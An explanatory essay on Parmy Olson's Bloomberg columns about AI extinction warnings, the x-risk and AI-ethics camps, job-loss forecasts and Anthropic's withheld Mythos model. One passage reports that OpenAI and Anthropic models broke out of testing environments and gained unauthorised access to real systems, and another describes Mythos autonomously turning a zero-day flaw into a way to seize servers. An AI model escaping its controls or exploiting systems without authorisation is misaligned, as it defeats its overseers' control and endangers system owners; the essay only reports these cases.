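# Parmy Olson on AI safety rhetoric: extinction warnings, near-term harms and Anthropic

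## Who Parmy Olson is, and the two camps in the AI risk debate

Parmy Olson is a technology columnist for Bloomberg Opinion. She works in London and writes about artificial intelligence (AI), social media and technology regulation. Since 2023 she has written repeatedly about why the people building AI keep warning that it could destroy humanity. By then, researchers had been arguing about AI's dangers for years and had split into two camps, one that gives priority to the risk of extinction and another that gives priority to the harm AI systems do now.

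Olson reported for Forbes and The Wall Street Journal before joining Bloomberg. At Forbes she covered Facebook's $19 billion purchase of WhatsApp, and her first book, *We Are Anonymous*, follows the hacker groups Anonymous and LulzSec. According to the podcast Keen On America, which interviewed her in November 2024, at the Journal she investigated companies that exaggerated what their AI could do, and she was the first to report that DeepMind, Google's leading AI laboratory, had secretly tried to break away from its parent company.

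Olson's columns are signed opinion, and the Taipei Times (2024) prints one with a notice that it may not reflect the views of Bloomberg's editorial board or owners. Newspapers reprint her columns under different headlines, so her argument should be taken from the text rather than the headline. One column from June 2023 ran as *Let's all calm down about AI's 'extinction risk'* (2023) and also as *We should worry more about AI's creators than AI itself*.

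### "Supremacy"

Olson's second book, *Supremacy: AI, ChatGPT and the Race That Will Change the World*, came out in September 2024. It is a double biography of Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as a nonprofit. She argues that both men set out to build AI for the good of humanity and tried to keep it away from the big technology companies, but came to depend on them because nobody else could pay for the computing power. DeepMind turned down $800 million from Facebook, she told Keen On America, because Mark Zuckerberg would not accept an ethics board with legal control over the technology. It took $650 million from Google, which agreed to such a board but never set one up. DeepMind's founders then spent years planning a separate organisation, and Google signed a term sheet promising it $15 billion over ten years before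 cancelling the plan. Altman restructured OpenAI as a "capped profit" company so that it could take billions from Microsoft. Publishers Weekly's *Supremacy* (2024) gives the same outline and concludes that humanitarian ideals in Silicon Valley quickly give way to profit-seeking.

The book won the Financial Times and Schroders Business Book of the Year award that December, as The Bookseller reported. Olson described it to Hendrix (2024), in *The Race for AI Supremacy*, as "a story about control", and said she would have called it *Governance* if anyone would buy a book with that title. She sees no malice in either founder. She was intrigued that both worried less about killer robots than about corporate control of AI, and that their precautions against it failed anyway.

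In *A new book chronicles the battle over AI*, Hiltzik (2024) admired the reporting in Olson's book but thought she was too captivated by AI's potential, and wondered whether the technology might fizzle out as other heavily promoted inventions had. Two years later, that doubt looks misplaced. His view of the catastrophe warnings was close to the one in Olson's columns, but harsher. He wrote that they are really meant to distract the public from more immediate commercial threats, such as the use of copyrighted books to train chatbots.

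### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches or surpasses people across most mental tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks. Neither has an agreed test, and Olson's usage varies. She describes AGI in *AI's Journey from Good Intentions to Supremacy and Exploitation* as software that could reason "as well as any human being", but elsewhere she has spoken of AI that surpasses our brains. She told Hendrix that the industry's faith in AGI resembled a religion, and repeated the phrase "rapture for nerds", which came from a man who was raised Southern Baptist and later worked with AGI companies. She still expected that a system with the general abilities the term describes would probably exist within ten years, and that people would then start calling it AGI.

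Existential risk, or x-risk, is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. In the second case, people could survive but lose the power to decide anything important. The worry predates ChatGPT. Brookings quotes a 2014 warning by the physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell, who wrote that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it and its long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all". *Supremacy* is almost entirely about who controls AI, while people who fear extinction are asking whether anyone will be able to control it.

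Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals and values its designers intend. In her June 2023 column, Olson explains it as designing AI to follow principles like integrity and kindness so that it is less likely to turn on us, and adds that she has "no issue with these scientists". Her description makes the job sound easier than it is, because choosing good principles is only part of it. It is harder to get a trained system to follow them in situations its training did not cover, and to find out whether it does.

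Longtermism is the view that protecting people who may live in the far future is a key moral priority of our time. *Existential alarms about AI and longtermism* (2023) quotes a critic of the view, Émile P. Torres, who traces it to a small group of theorists, mostly in Oxford, and to the work of Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. Longtermism is linked to AI by a way of comparing risks, in which the probability of each is multiplied by the size of the loss. The loss from extinction would include everyone now alive and all the generations who might have followed, so even a slim chance of it can outweigh a likely but smaller harm.

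Olson gives the reasoning in its most extreme form, that "a tiny risk with infinite cost should be a major priority". Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues do the same in their 2023 essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, and compare it with Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because damnation would be infinitely bad, however unlikely. They point out that an infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the argument reaches its conclusion without anyone asking how likely the event is.

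That is a fair objection to arguments that use infinities, but the case for worrying about extinction doesn't depend on infinities or on counting future generations. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing the roughly eight billion people alive today is an expected loss of eight million lives, which most governments would treat as an emergency. The remaining question is whether one in a thousand is anywhere near the right probability.

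### Spring 2023

Three events within ten weeks brought this argument to the public. In mid-March, OpenAI announced GPT-4, a much stronger successor to the model behind the first ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop by themselves. It described an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could understand or reliably control. More than 31,000 people have signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks on which modern AI runs. Mila, the Quebec institute he founded, announced his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.

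On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, another of those pioneers, confirmed that he had left Google. He said he left so he could talk about AI's dangers without considering the effect on the company, which he thought had "acted very responsibly". DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) lists his worries, including convincing fake images, lost jobs and machines that outsmart people. He had once thought such machines were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. As recently as 2021, in a speech quoted in CNN's *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology's 'dangers'*, he called autonomous weapons far more immediate and terrifying than robots taking over, which he still considered "a very long way off".

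On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names Hinton and Bengio first, along with the heads of three frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models: Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign.

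The statement of 30 May was easy to sign because it was a single sentence with no probability, date or policy. People who wanted a ban on advanced AI and people who wanted a modest research budget could both sign it. It made no specific demand of AI labs, whereas the pause letter had called on all of them to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months.

### What each camp fears, and on what evidence

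The x-risk camp consists of researchers and campaigners who treat existential risk from AI as a leading priority, including Bengio and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. They fear that developers will build systems more capable than people before anyone knows how to control them. In 2023 their evidence was mostly argument and extrapolation. The pause letter cites works such as Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's study of why a capable system might seek power. Hinton's reasoning was simpler. He suggested comparing AI five years ago with AI now, then said to "take the difference and propagate it forwards".

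That evidence has since become more concrete. In the summer of 2026, PBS reported, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The incidents show that a system can escape its controls in practice, which critics in 2023 could still dismiss as a film plot. They fall far short of extinction and are little guide to how large a disaster could become.

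The camp wants limits on the most advanced AI. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked for shared safety rules, outside audits, a new regulator and official tracking of large pools of computing power. By September 2025, it was calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only with strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

Researchers in the AI-ethics camp focus first on present harms such as bias, opacity, loss of privacy and the exploitation of workers. Its best-known members include the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender. With Margaret Mitchell, Angelina McMillan-Major and others, they wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. They warned that these models absorb prejudice from their training text and that their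 growth harms the environment. Gebru and Mitchell both lost their jobs working on ethics at Google. Gebru left in December 2020, during a dispute over the paper and about three months before its publication, although Olson places both departures after the paper.

The camp points to harms that have already happened to people. An essay in Scientific American lists wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through software that manages workers. The camp's members want rules for the companies responsible. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, issued through DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, says that AI's harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations" and asks regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

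They issued it to rebuke the pause letter, which had cited their paper as support. Mitchell told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4", and that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have".

A record of past harm is strong evidence about the systems that caused it, but it can't settle what more capable ones might do. Richards and colleagues, three academics and a Google vice president, tried to answer that question. They argued that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting, or altering the environment, and that AI in 2023 couldn't do any of these to us because it depended on people for its electricity and chips. A machine that could do without humans would need a fully automated economy, from mines to data centres, and each step towards one would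 be a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that people would intervene. Somebody has to notice the checkpoint and then stop, putting themselves at a disadvantage while competitors carry on. Olson did not write *Supremacy* as an argument for the x-risk camp, but it serves as one because it describes founders who saw a danger coming, drew up safeguards and gave them up under commercial pressure.

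The two camps also disagree about whether attention to extinction comes at the expense of present harms. Richards and colleagues hold that making extinction a priority may weaken efforts against known harms, and that "the converse is not true". Hendrycks denied that anyone had to choose, and in the Center for AI Safety's own release he named misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks to address alongside extinction. Some of the camps' demands overlap. The pause letter calls for liability for AI-caused harm and for outside audits, which anyone in the AI-ethics camp could support. VentureBeat reported in 2023 that Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind had signed the same statement on AI harms. Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser who shared the statement, cited a working group's view that present harms and uncertain future hazards both deserve urgent attention.

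The heads of the frontier labs don't fit well into either camp, because they signed the extinction statement and kept building AI. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, complained in an essay quoted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* that the "loudest prophets of superintelligence" are the people making it. That describes Altman, Hassabis and Amodei well enough, but not the whole x-risk camp, which also includes Bengio and Russell, who are professors, and Hinton, who had given up his post at Google. Olson criticized these three lab heads in June 2023, when she sided largely with the AI-ethics camp. She was still writing about Amodei's company in September 2026, when she asked it to halt its most advanced research.

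## The 2023 columns on extinction warnings

Olson wrote two columns on extinction warnings in May and June 2023. In the June column, which has the fuller argument, she claims that warnings about AI killing everyone help the companies that build it by making the product sound powerful and drawing attention away from rules that would cost those companies money. In the May column, which is about longtermism, she is kinder to the companies' leaders and gives some of her better evidence.

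### The June column

Olson starts with a false story that several news outlets had just reported, in which a military drone attacked its operator after deciding that the human stood in the way of its objective. The attack was then said to have happened in a simulation, but nobody had run one. An Air Force colonel had described a thought experiment at a conference as though it were real. Olson expected people to remember the story anyway, because it played on old fears of "runaway gods and machines". The episode shows how fast a frightening AI story can spread. But a false report about one drone is not evidence that AI is safe, and Olson does not estimate in the column how likely extinction is.

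Olson accepted the approach of scientists working on alignment, but she wrote that the extinction threat had become so respectable among the public that you could raise it at dinner with your in-laws and everyone would nod. She called this "ludicrous" and "great news for leading AI companies".

Part of her reason is the marketing argument that warnings of AI's danger help sell it by advertising its power. A manager who hears that a technology might one day wipe out the human race may conclude that it could do a lot for the business today. Vague warnings work best because people fill in the blanks with their imagination. Her precedent is DeepMind, whose founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg had talked openly about the existential threat from AGI more than a decade earlier, while raising money from Peter Thiel and other big investors.

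She also argues that talk of extinction is a distraction, drawing attention and regulation away from near-term harms, the damage AI systems already do or could soon do to identifiable people. The European Union was about to vote on its AI Act, which would have forced OpenAI to disclose any copyrighted material it had used to develop ChatGPT. Sam Altman said OpenAI would "cease operating" in the EU because of the law, then backtracked. In the United States, an advocacy group had asked the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, to investigate OpenAI and hold it to the agency's standard that AI should be "transparent, explainable [and] fair".

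Her longest example is about the companies' own researchers. Between 2015 and 2020, Google, Microsoft and Twitter had strong teams studying how AI could spread bias, invade privacy and damage the environment. As they found more, their employers' business models looked increasingly like part of the problem. "Stochastic Parrots", a paper Gebru and Mitchell co-wrote, criticised the kind of language model Google was building. Olson writes that Google fired both women, and that Microsoft and Twitter later dismantled their ethics teams. Alexa Hagerty, an anthropologist affiliated with the University of Cambridge, told Olson that other researchers concluded from this that companies hire people to raise ethical concerns but, in effect, tell them "do not raise the ones we don't like".

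Olson ends the column by arguing that people who fear catastrophe should want transparency too, because nobody will be able to control future systems that are closed to inspection, especially if nobody has learned how to inspect them. She cites a May 2023 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* as a sign that explaining an AI system's behaviour is less hopeless than many experts had thought. She also asks why companies such as OpenAI would build the technology if they truly believed there was even a tiny chance it could wipe out civilisation.

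### The May column

About three weeks earlier, *Don't Go Down That AI Longtermism Rabbit Hole* (Olson, 2023) had opened with Altman's testimony before Congress that week. Senator Richard Blumenthal said his "biggest nightmare" was a new industrial revolution that would displace millions of workers. Altman thought jobs would get better and said his greatest fear was that AI would "cause significant harm to the world". The senators seemed to go along with him. This moved the discussion from a harm with obvious victims, which Congress could do something about, to one too general for any committee to draft a bill on.

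In this column she blames an ideology, longtermism, more than salesmanship. She traces it from the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit in 1984 to William MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, which Elon Musk called "a close match for my philosophy". She thinks it appeals to engineers because it turns moral questions into sums, such as weighing the 7.8 billion people alive today against 80 trillion who could be born in the future. She also thinks following such sums to the extreme leads people to neglect present suffering and erodes empathy.

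She also traces OpenAI's funding. Musk and Thiel donated in 2015 because OpenAI promised to build AI that would not destroy us. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the charity of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave it $30 million, citing the "global catastrophic risk" of advanced AI. Two senior OpenAI researchers advised the charity and shared a house with its executive director, who was engaged to another OpenAI scientist. After OpenAI restructured and took Microsoft's money, Microsoft stood to profit from research that donors had funded to protect humanity.

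Olson says here that technologists like Altman "certainly mean well", and she accuses nobody of pretending. She reports as fact that he "has long believed" superintelligent machines threaten humanity, which is hard to reconcile with her question in June about whether companies like his could truly believe it.

### Whether the warnings help the companies

When Olson calls talk of world-destroying AI a "masterful marketing ploy", she is claiming that AI companies issue such warnings in order to benefit from them. Nearly all her evidence is about whether the companies benefit, rather than why they issue the warnings.

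Writers who took up the argument in 2026 differ on this point. In October, Serazio's *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) argued only that extinction warnings can double as a sales pitch, which could be true even if every executive who gave one was terrified. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) goes further, arguing that insiders who warn of extinction mean that their own work is "maximally important" and deserves unprecedented investment.

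Even the claim about benefit needs better evidence than the DeepMind story. Thiel's investment shows that the warnings did not put him off, but it does not show that they won him over. The donations to OpenAI in the May column are stronger evidence, since those donors gave because of the danger. But they already feared AI and were paying for a safer version of it, so their gifts do little to explain why an insurance company would buy a chatbot.

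Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), most of them academic philosophers, found no evidence in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that talk of extinction had caused the growth in generative AI funding, which had risen nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the rush to build more AI then made people worry. They also point out that tobacco and energy companies have typically played down the dangers of what they sell, so an AI company that advertised its product's danger would be unusual.

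In July 2026, *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) described a commercial about asking the "hard questions" of AI. A company doesn't pay for such an advertisement if it expects the subject to drive customers away. Fear of AI seems to have helped finance OpenAI in its early years, and at least one company now seems to find danger compatible with its brand, though nobody has shown that danger sells much software.

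### Whether the companies mean it

In October 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander criticized "cynical commentators" in general in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). They hold that AI companies talk about extinction to hype their products, to distract from present harms, or to bring in rules that only a few large firms could meet. He calls all of these explanations "clearly false".

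He first argues that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at big AI conferences, most of them academics without a company affiliation. Over half put the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 10% or more, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. He also cites Hinton and Bengio, and people who made sacrifices to leave the companies. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, a refusal that could have cost him $2 million in shares. Paul Christiano left the same company in 2021 to found an alignment nonprofit. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that, in September 2026, Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss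 of control in the very near term.

Alexander's other main argument is that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. He details the case of Dario Amodei, who took part in a long debate about superintelligence and human survival in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, Amodei worked at OpenAI, mainly on safety, and voiced concern about an arms race in which companies would neglect safety. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI labs that would eventually answer to an international body modelled on NATO. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise money and win.

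This history is strong evidence against the idea that Amodei invented his fears to sell a product. Olson herself reports that Hassabis and Legg warned about AGI long before they had anything like ChatGPT to sell, which supports Alexander's argument. The history also suggests an answer to her question about why anyone would build something they thought so dangerous. A person who expects others to build it anyway may think it safer to get there first. Someone can believe this sincerely even if it is also very convenient for them.

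Sincerity in 2013 doesn't show how a company uses the same fear once it has a communications department and investors. Executives can choose which dangers to mention, and how vaguely, without saying anything they don't believe. Altman's answer to Blumenthal could have been honest and still suited OpenAI better than a conversation about unemployment.

The survey evidence is weaker than Alexander makes it sound. To show that outsiders are as worried as insiders, he would have to compare the two, and a poll made up mostly of academics can't do that. A larger survey by University College London, conducted in the summer of 2024, allows some comparisons between sectors. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed its 4,260 responses and found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI's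 risks. That is the opposite of what one might expect if the warnings were a company line, though few of the respondents would have been executives.

The same survey is also awkward for Alexander because only about 3% of respondents named existential risk when asked an open question about what one thing worried them most about AI. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Adding the answers about alignment and control, advanced AI and human disempowerment raises the 3% to at most about 10%. The survey had its own self-selection problem, since fewer than 8% of the researchers invited started it.

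These results come from different questions, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. A researcher can think AI has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe and still worry more, day to day, about fake videos. Even so, it is odd for people who give catastrophe those odds to name something else as their greatest worry. Some of them may never have thought about a probability before they filled in the questionnaire.

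Critics say something similar about the surveys Alexander relies on, which come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports objections to how the surveys frame the question, and O'Donovan and colleagues complain that the surveys treat researchers as if they could foresee the future. Katja Grace, the surveys' lead author, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had led people to underrate the method.

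Whatever their faults, these surveys are hard to reconcile with the claim in Olson's May column that computer scientists "tend to agree there is only a tiny chance" of AI wiping out humanity. Five months after the column, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. An earlier version of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), reported that between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Concern may well have grown since then. In November 2026 Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development.

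The AI critic Gary Marcus thinks that many people inside the companies are sincere but wrong. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, said on television that humanity might not survive the next five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, dismissed the prediction but valued Coxon's account as a glimpse of what people at both companies were thinking.

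### Whether extinction talk crowds out other harms

Marcus also thinks constant attention to the end of the world has made AI's present harms worse. This is the distraction argument again, and it can be tested at least roughly, unlike a claim about motive.

The cases in Olson's June column don't test well the claim that extinction warnings distract from near-term harms. Gebru left Google more than two years before the open letters of 2023, so that spring's warnings can't explain her departure. Her case and Mitchell's support a simpler point, that companies will get rid of researchers whose findings threaten the business, even without extinction warnings as cover. The AI Act is also a poor example, because the EU adopted it in 2024, a year after extinction became a common topic of conversation, and it still requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training material.

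Swoboda and colleagues break the argument into steps. Talk of extinction supposedly increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, turns public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. These effects then supposedly distract people from present harms. The researchers call these claims "largely unsupported". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed one about catastrophic risk, the opposite of what one would expect if the argument were right. One of the researchers works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so they are not neutral.

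They rely on an analysis of five kinds of evidence, nearly all from 2023, by an AI governance researcher whose own work is closer to the x-risk camp. The first kind was policy. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 addressed bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights. The British government's AI Safety Summit that November was evidence to the contrary, since three of its four round tables on risk covered matters related to extinction. The researcher considered this weaker evidence because an international summit naturally concentrates on global dangers.

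Google searches for leading AI ethicists and their organisations held steady or rose after extinction entered the news. The researcher also built a statistical model that controlled for general interest in AI, and found that interest in extinction had no clear effect on searches for most topics. As interest in extinction rose, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, and searches for copyright fell by about the same amount. The fall slightly supports Olson, who said the companies wanted people to forget about copyright. But most people who search for "copyright" are not thinking about AI, and the result holds only if nothing else affected both kinds of search at once.

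Prominent ethicists gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before, and their organisations kept raising money. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, and that November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Grants take months to arrange, however, so a shift in donors' priorities might not yet have shown. Finally, the researcher made a comparison with environmentalism, where concern about climate change does not seem to have stopped rich countries from cleaning their air, but was unsure how much this proved.

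This evidence cannot show how much attention present harms would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction. ChatGPT made every AI subject more popular in 2023, and a topic can get more attention while its share of the total falls. The evidence does count against the strongest version of the claim, that one fear drives out the other. Swoboda and colleagues allow for a narrower version, in which companies could cause some distraction by speaking abstractly, and only about systems that do not exist yet, while playing down the harms of existing ones. That fairly describes what Olson saw at the Senate hearing, so the hearing is better evidence for the distraction argument than anything in her June column, although it was only one exchange.

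### How far Olson agrees with the AI-ethics camp

In 2023 Olson shared most of the AI-ethics camp's priorities. In her May column she gave the same examples of harm as the camp, such as biased hiring tools, unfair loans, racial profiling by police, and X-ray-reading software that works badly for women because its makers trained it mostly on men. Like the camp, she holds companies responsible, and she wants them to open their systems to scrutiny.

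Olson is more willing than many in the camp to take extinction seriously. Swoboda and colleagues report that Gebru treats the whole subject as a diversion promoted by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Olson writes that existential risk is a real concern and that the choice "doesn't have to be an either-or dilemma". She accepts alignment research as legitimate, and by 2024 she expected something like AGI within about ten years. By contrast, AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) criticizes AI's leading proponents for treating AGI's arrival as inevitable.

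Mitchell, her main source in May, doesn't fit the division neatly either. She told Olson that she went into AI ethics after realising in 2015 that a model trained to find blue and purple skies beautiful might set off a bomb to produce the same colours. This is a textbook alignment problem, in which a machine pursues the goal it has learned and disregards everything its makers left out. Mitchell's remedy is to examine what a model learns from its training data, and she told Olson that making the data more representative can also protect against some catastrophic risks. It probably wouldn't in this example, because even a perfectly balanced collection of sunsets would teach the machine nothing about bombs.

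Mitchell also said that people jailed because of facial recognition could reasonably be said to face an existential risk already, and Olson ends the May column on that thought. The comparison is powerful, but it changes the meaning of the term, because a wrongful imprisonment can ruin a life without being evidence about whether humanity will keep control of its machines.

Her June claim that transparency now will help prevent catastrophe later is more persuasive, although whether it holds depends on what companies have to reveal. Outside auditors who could examine how a model works would be useful against bias now and might later catch a dangerous system. A list of the copyrighted books used to train ChatGPT would help the writers of those books, but it would not show anyone how to control later models.

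## Lost jobs, hacking and other near-term harms

By 2026 the heads of AI companies were talking less about extinction and more about unemployment and hacking. Olson had wanted more attention to near-term harms, but she criticized these warnings too. In February she asked for evidence that professional jobs were about to vanish, in April she called the new warnings a sales pitch, and in June she argued that AI was more likely to make jobs worse than to eliminate them.

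### The February column: where is the evidence?

The February column answers a post by Matt Shumer, a technology entrepreneur and investor, which had more than 80 million views on X. In "Something Big Is Happening", Shumer wrote that AI would soon take over the work of lawyers and wealth managers, through tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which writes software, and Claude Cowork, which handles office tasks. Shares had already fallen earlier that month after Anthropic released 11 plugins for Cowork, including one for legal work. Olson (2026), in *The AI panic ignores something important*, found no hard data in the post's 4,783 words. Shumer offered anecdotes instead, such as leaving his laptop and coming back to finished code, or a friend's law firm replacing its junior lawyers.

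Olson's own evidence was better. National productivity was up slightly but within its historic range, and the Yale Budget Lab had found no discernible disruption to the broader labour market since ChatGPT's launch. In a randomised trial by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, experienced software developers took 19% longer to complete their tasks when they used AI tools. In a Harvard Business Review survey of more than 1,000 executives, many had laid people off because of what they expected AI to be able to do, but only 2% had cut jobs because of AI they had already introduced. Klarna, a Swedish financial technology company, replaced 700 customer-service staff with AI and had to hire people again when quality fell.

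This evidence supports Olson's account of the labour market in February 2026, but it is weaker against the forecasts. Dario Amodei said in May 2025, and again in January 2026, that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years. He could still be right even if the labour market was calm a few weeks after his second warning. The METR trial tested tools from the first half of 2025, which were older than the ones that impressed Shumer, and it measured how fast experienced programmers worked, not whether employers would keep hiring beginners.

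The survey of executives also points to a harm Olson mentions only in passing. If companies lay people off because they expect AI to do the work, people can lose their jobs even if that forecast turns out to be wrong. Exaggerated talk about AI would then itself be a near-term harm.

Olson writes that AI's impact can be "both overhyped and real". She compares it with the internet, which proved as transformative as people had claimed but took longer than investors expected. She also says that nobody, including the AI labs, knows what is coming. Yet she ends by predicting that AI's impact will be "uneven, gradual and impossible to predict", and she can't know that it will be gradual if it is impossible to predict.

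### The April column: fear as a sales pitch

Olson (2026) returned to the marketing argument on 9 April in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, which The Straits Times also ran as *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*. She called fear "the ultimate sales pitch". She wrote that Sam Altman had said "We face existential risk" in 2023, but that this kind of doom had gone out of fashion and the industry now had two new bogeymen, job losses and cyberattacks.

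The column's companion video adds two steps that were missing in 2023. First, AI companies now offer to fix the problems they announce, which makes them look indispensable. That month, for example, OpenAI published an "industrial policy" blueprint, which The New Republic described as a set of progressive-sounding proposals to ease a supposedly inevitable transition to superintelligence. Second, people tend to trust someone who admits to risks, so a candid warning can be more persuasive than a boast.

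The point about trust is plausible, but it makes the marketing argument harder to test, because a company can be accused of deceiving the public if it hides a danger and of selling something if it discloses one. Telling an honest warning from a sales pitch requires checking whether the danger is real and whether the company gives anything up because of it.

The change of subject also weakens Olson's distraction argument. In 2023 she criticized Altman for steering senators away from the subject of unemployment. By 2026 he and Amodei were talking about it, often in alarming terms, and she objected to that too. Her two criticisms could both be right, but an executive who warns about lost jobs is not distracting anyone from them, so her case now depends on whether the warnings are exaggerated.

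On jobs, she had some evidence that they were, but she had less on hacking. Anthropic had just said that its forthcoming model, Mythos, was too dangerous to release widely, and that only a few vetted companies, including Apple and Amazon, could use it. The model had found "zero-day" vulnerabilities in several operating systems, which are flaws that the software's makers don't know about and so have had zero days to fix. Olson called the company's evidence "unsettling" and wrote that the flaws could let an attacker shut down or control systems.

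Another columnist, writing on ArcaMax, cited an example from Anthropic in which Mythos found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 17 years in an operating system used by thousands of companies, including Netflix and Sony. Mythos then worked out, without human help, how to use the flaw to take control of any server running that system. Finding a flaw helps defenders repair it, but the second step matters more for security because it produces the working attack a criminal needs.

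Claims like these are easier to check than a forecast about employment in 2030, because the people who maintain the software can look for the flaw. If they are marketing at all, they are a different kind, because a company that withholds a product gives up sales. In the video, Olson cites the precedent of a model that OpenAI held back as too dangerous and later released, with more publicity than harm. That case shows that a lab can misjudge a danger or profit from announcing one, but it doesn't show that a later and far more capable model was harmless.

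### What happened after Mythos

About two months after warning in April that the model was too dangerous for the public, Anthropic put a version with safeguards on general sale. Critics took this as proof that the warning had been hype.

The timing does make Anthropic's language look overdone, and the company got both publicity from withholding the model and income from selling it. But the version it sold was not quite the one it had withheld. A delay also gives software makers time to repair flaws before attackers can use the same tool to find them, which is a sensible reason to restrict a model at first and sell it later. The date of sale doesn't show that the danger was invented. Critics would need evidence that the flaws were trivial, or that the safeguards did nothing and no harm followed.

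Evidence of the wider danger also came from outside Anthropic. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in January 2024 that attackers of all kinds were already using AI to some degree. It expected AI to increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the following two years, mainly by improving existing methods. Attackers can use cheap open models, which anyone can download and run, or buy access to commercial models from illicit resellers.

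So AI-assisted hacking was a real problem, however much the companies gained by warning of it. An agency with no AI to sell had also warned of it, and an organisation that dismissed the whole subject as a sales pitch in April would have been ignoring that warning.

This doesn't show that Mythos was as dangerous as Anthropic said. An attacker can break into a badly maintained system with a cheap model that tries known methods thousands of times, and doesn't need one that finds 17-year-old flaws. Zero-day attacks are different, because even a careful organisation can't install a repair that doesn't exist yet. But a lack of such attacks would be equally consistent with Anthropic's view that restricting the model and repairing the flaws prevented the worst, and with the critics' view that the worst was never likely.

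One company can also achieve only so much by withholding one model. Vetting customers doesn't stop people from using open models, and it works less well when access is resold to people the company hasn't vetted.

### The June column: worse jobs

By June the forecasts had changed, and so had the focus of Olson's criticism. She wrote in *The AI jobs crisis no one is talking about* that the most likely result was "a quiet degradation of the quality of the jobs that remain", rather than mass unemployment or a productivity utopia.

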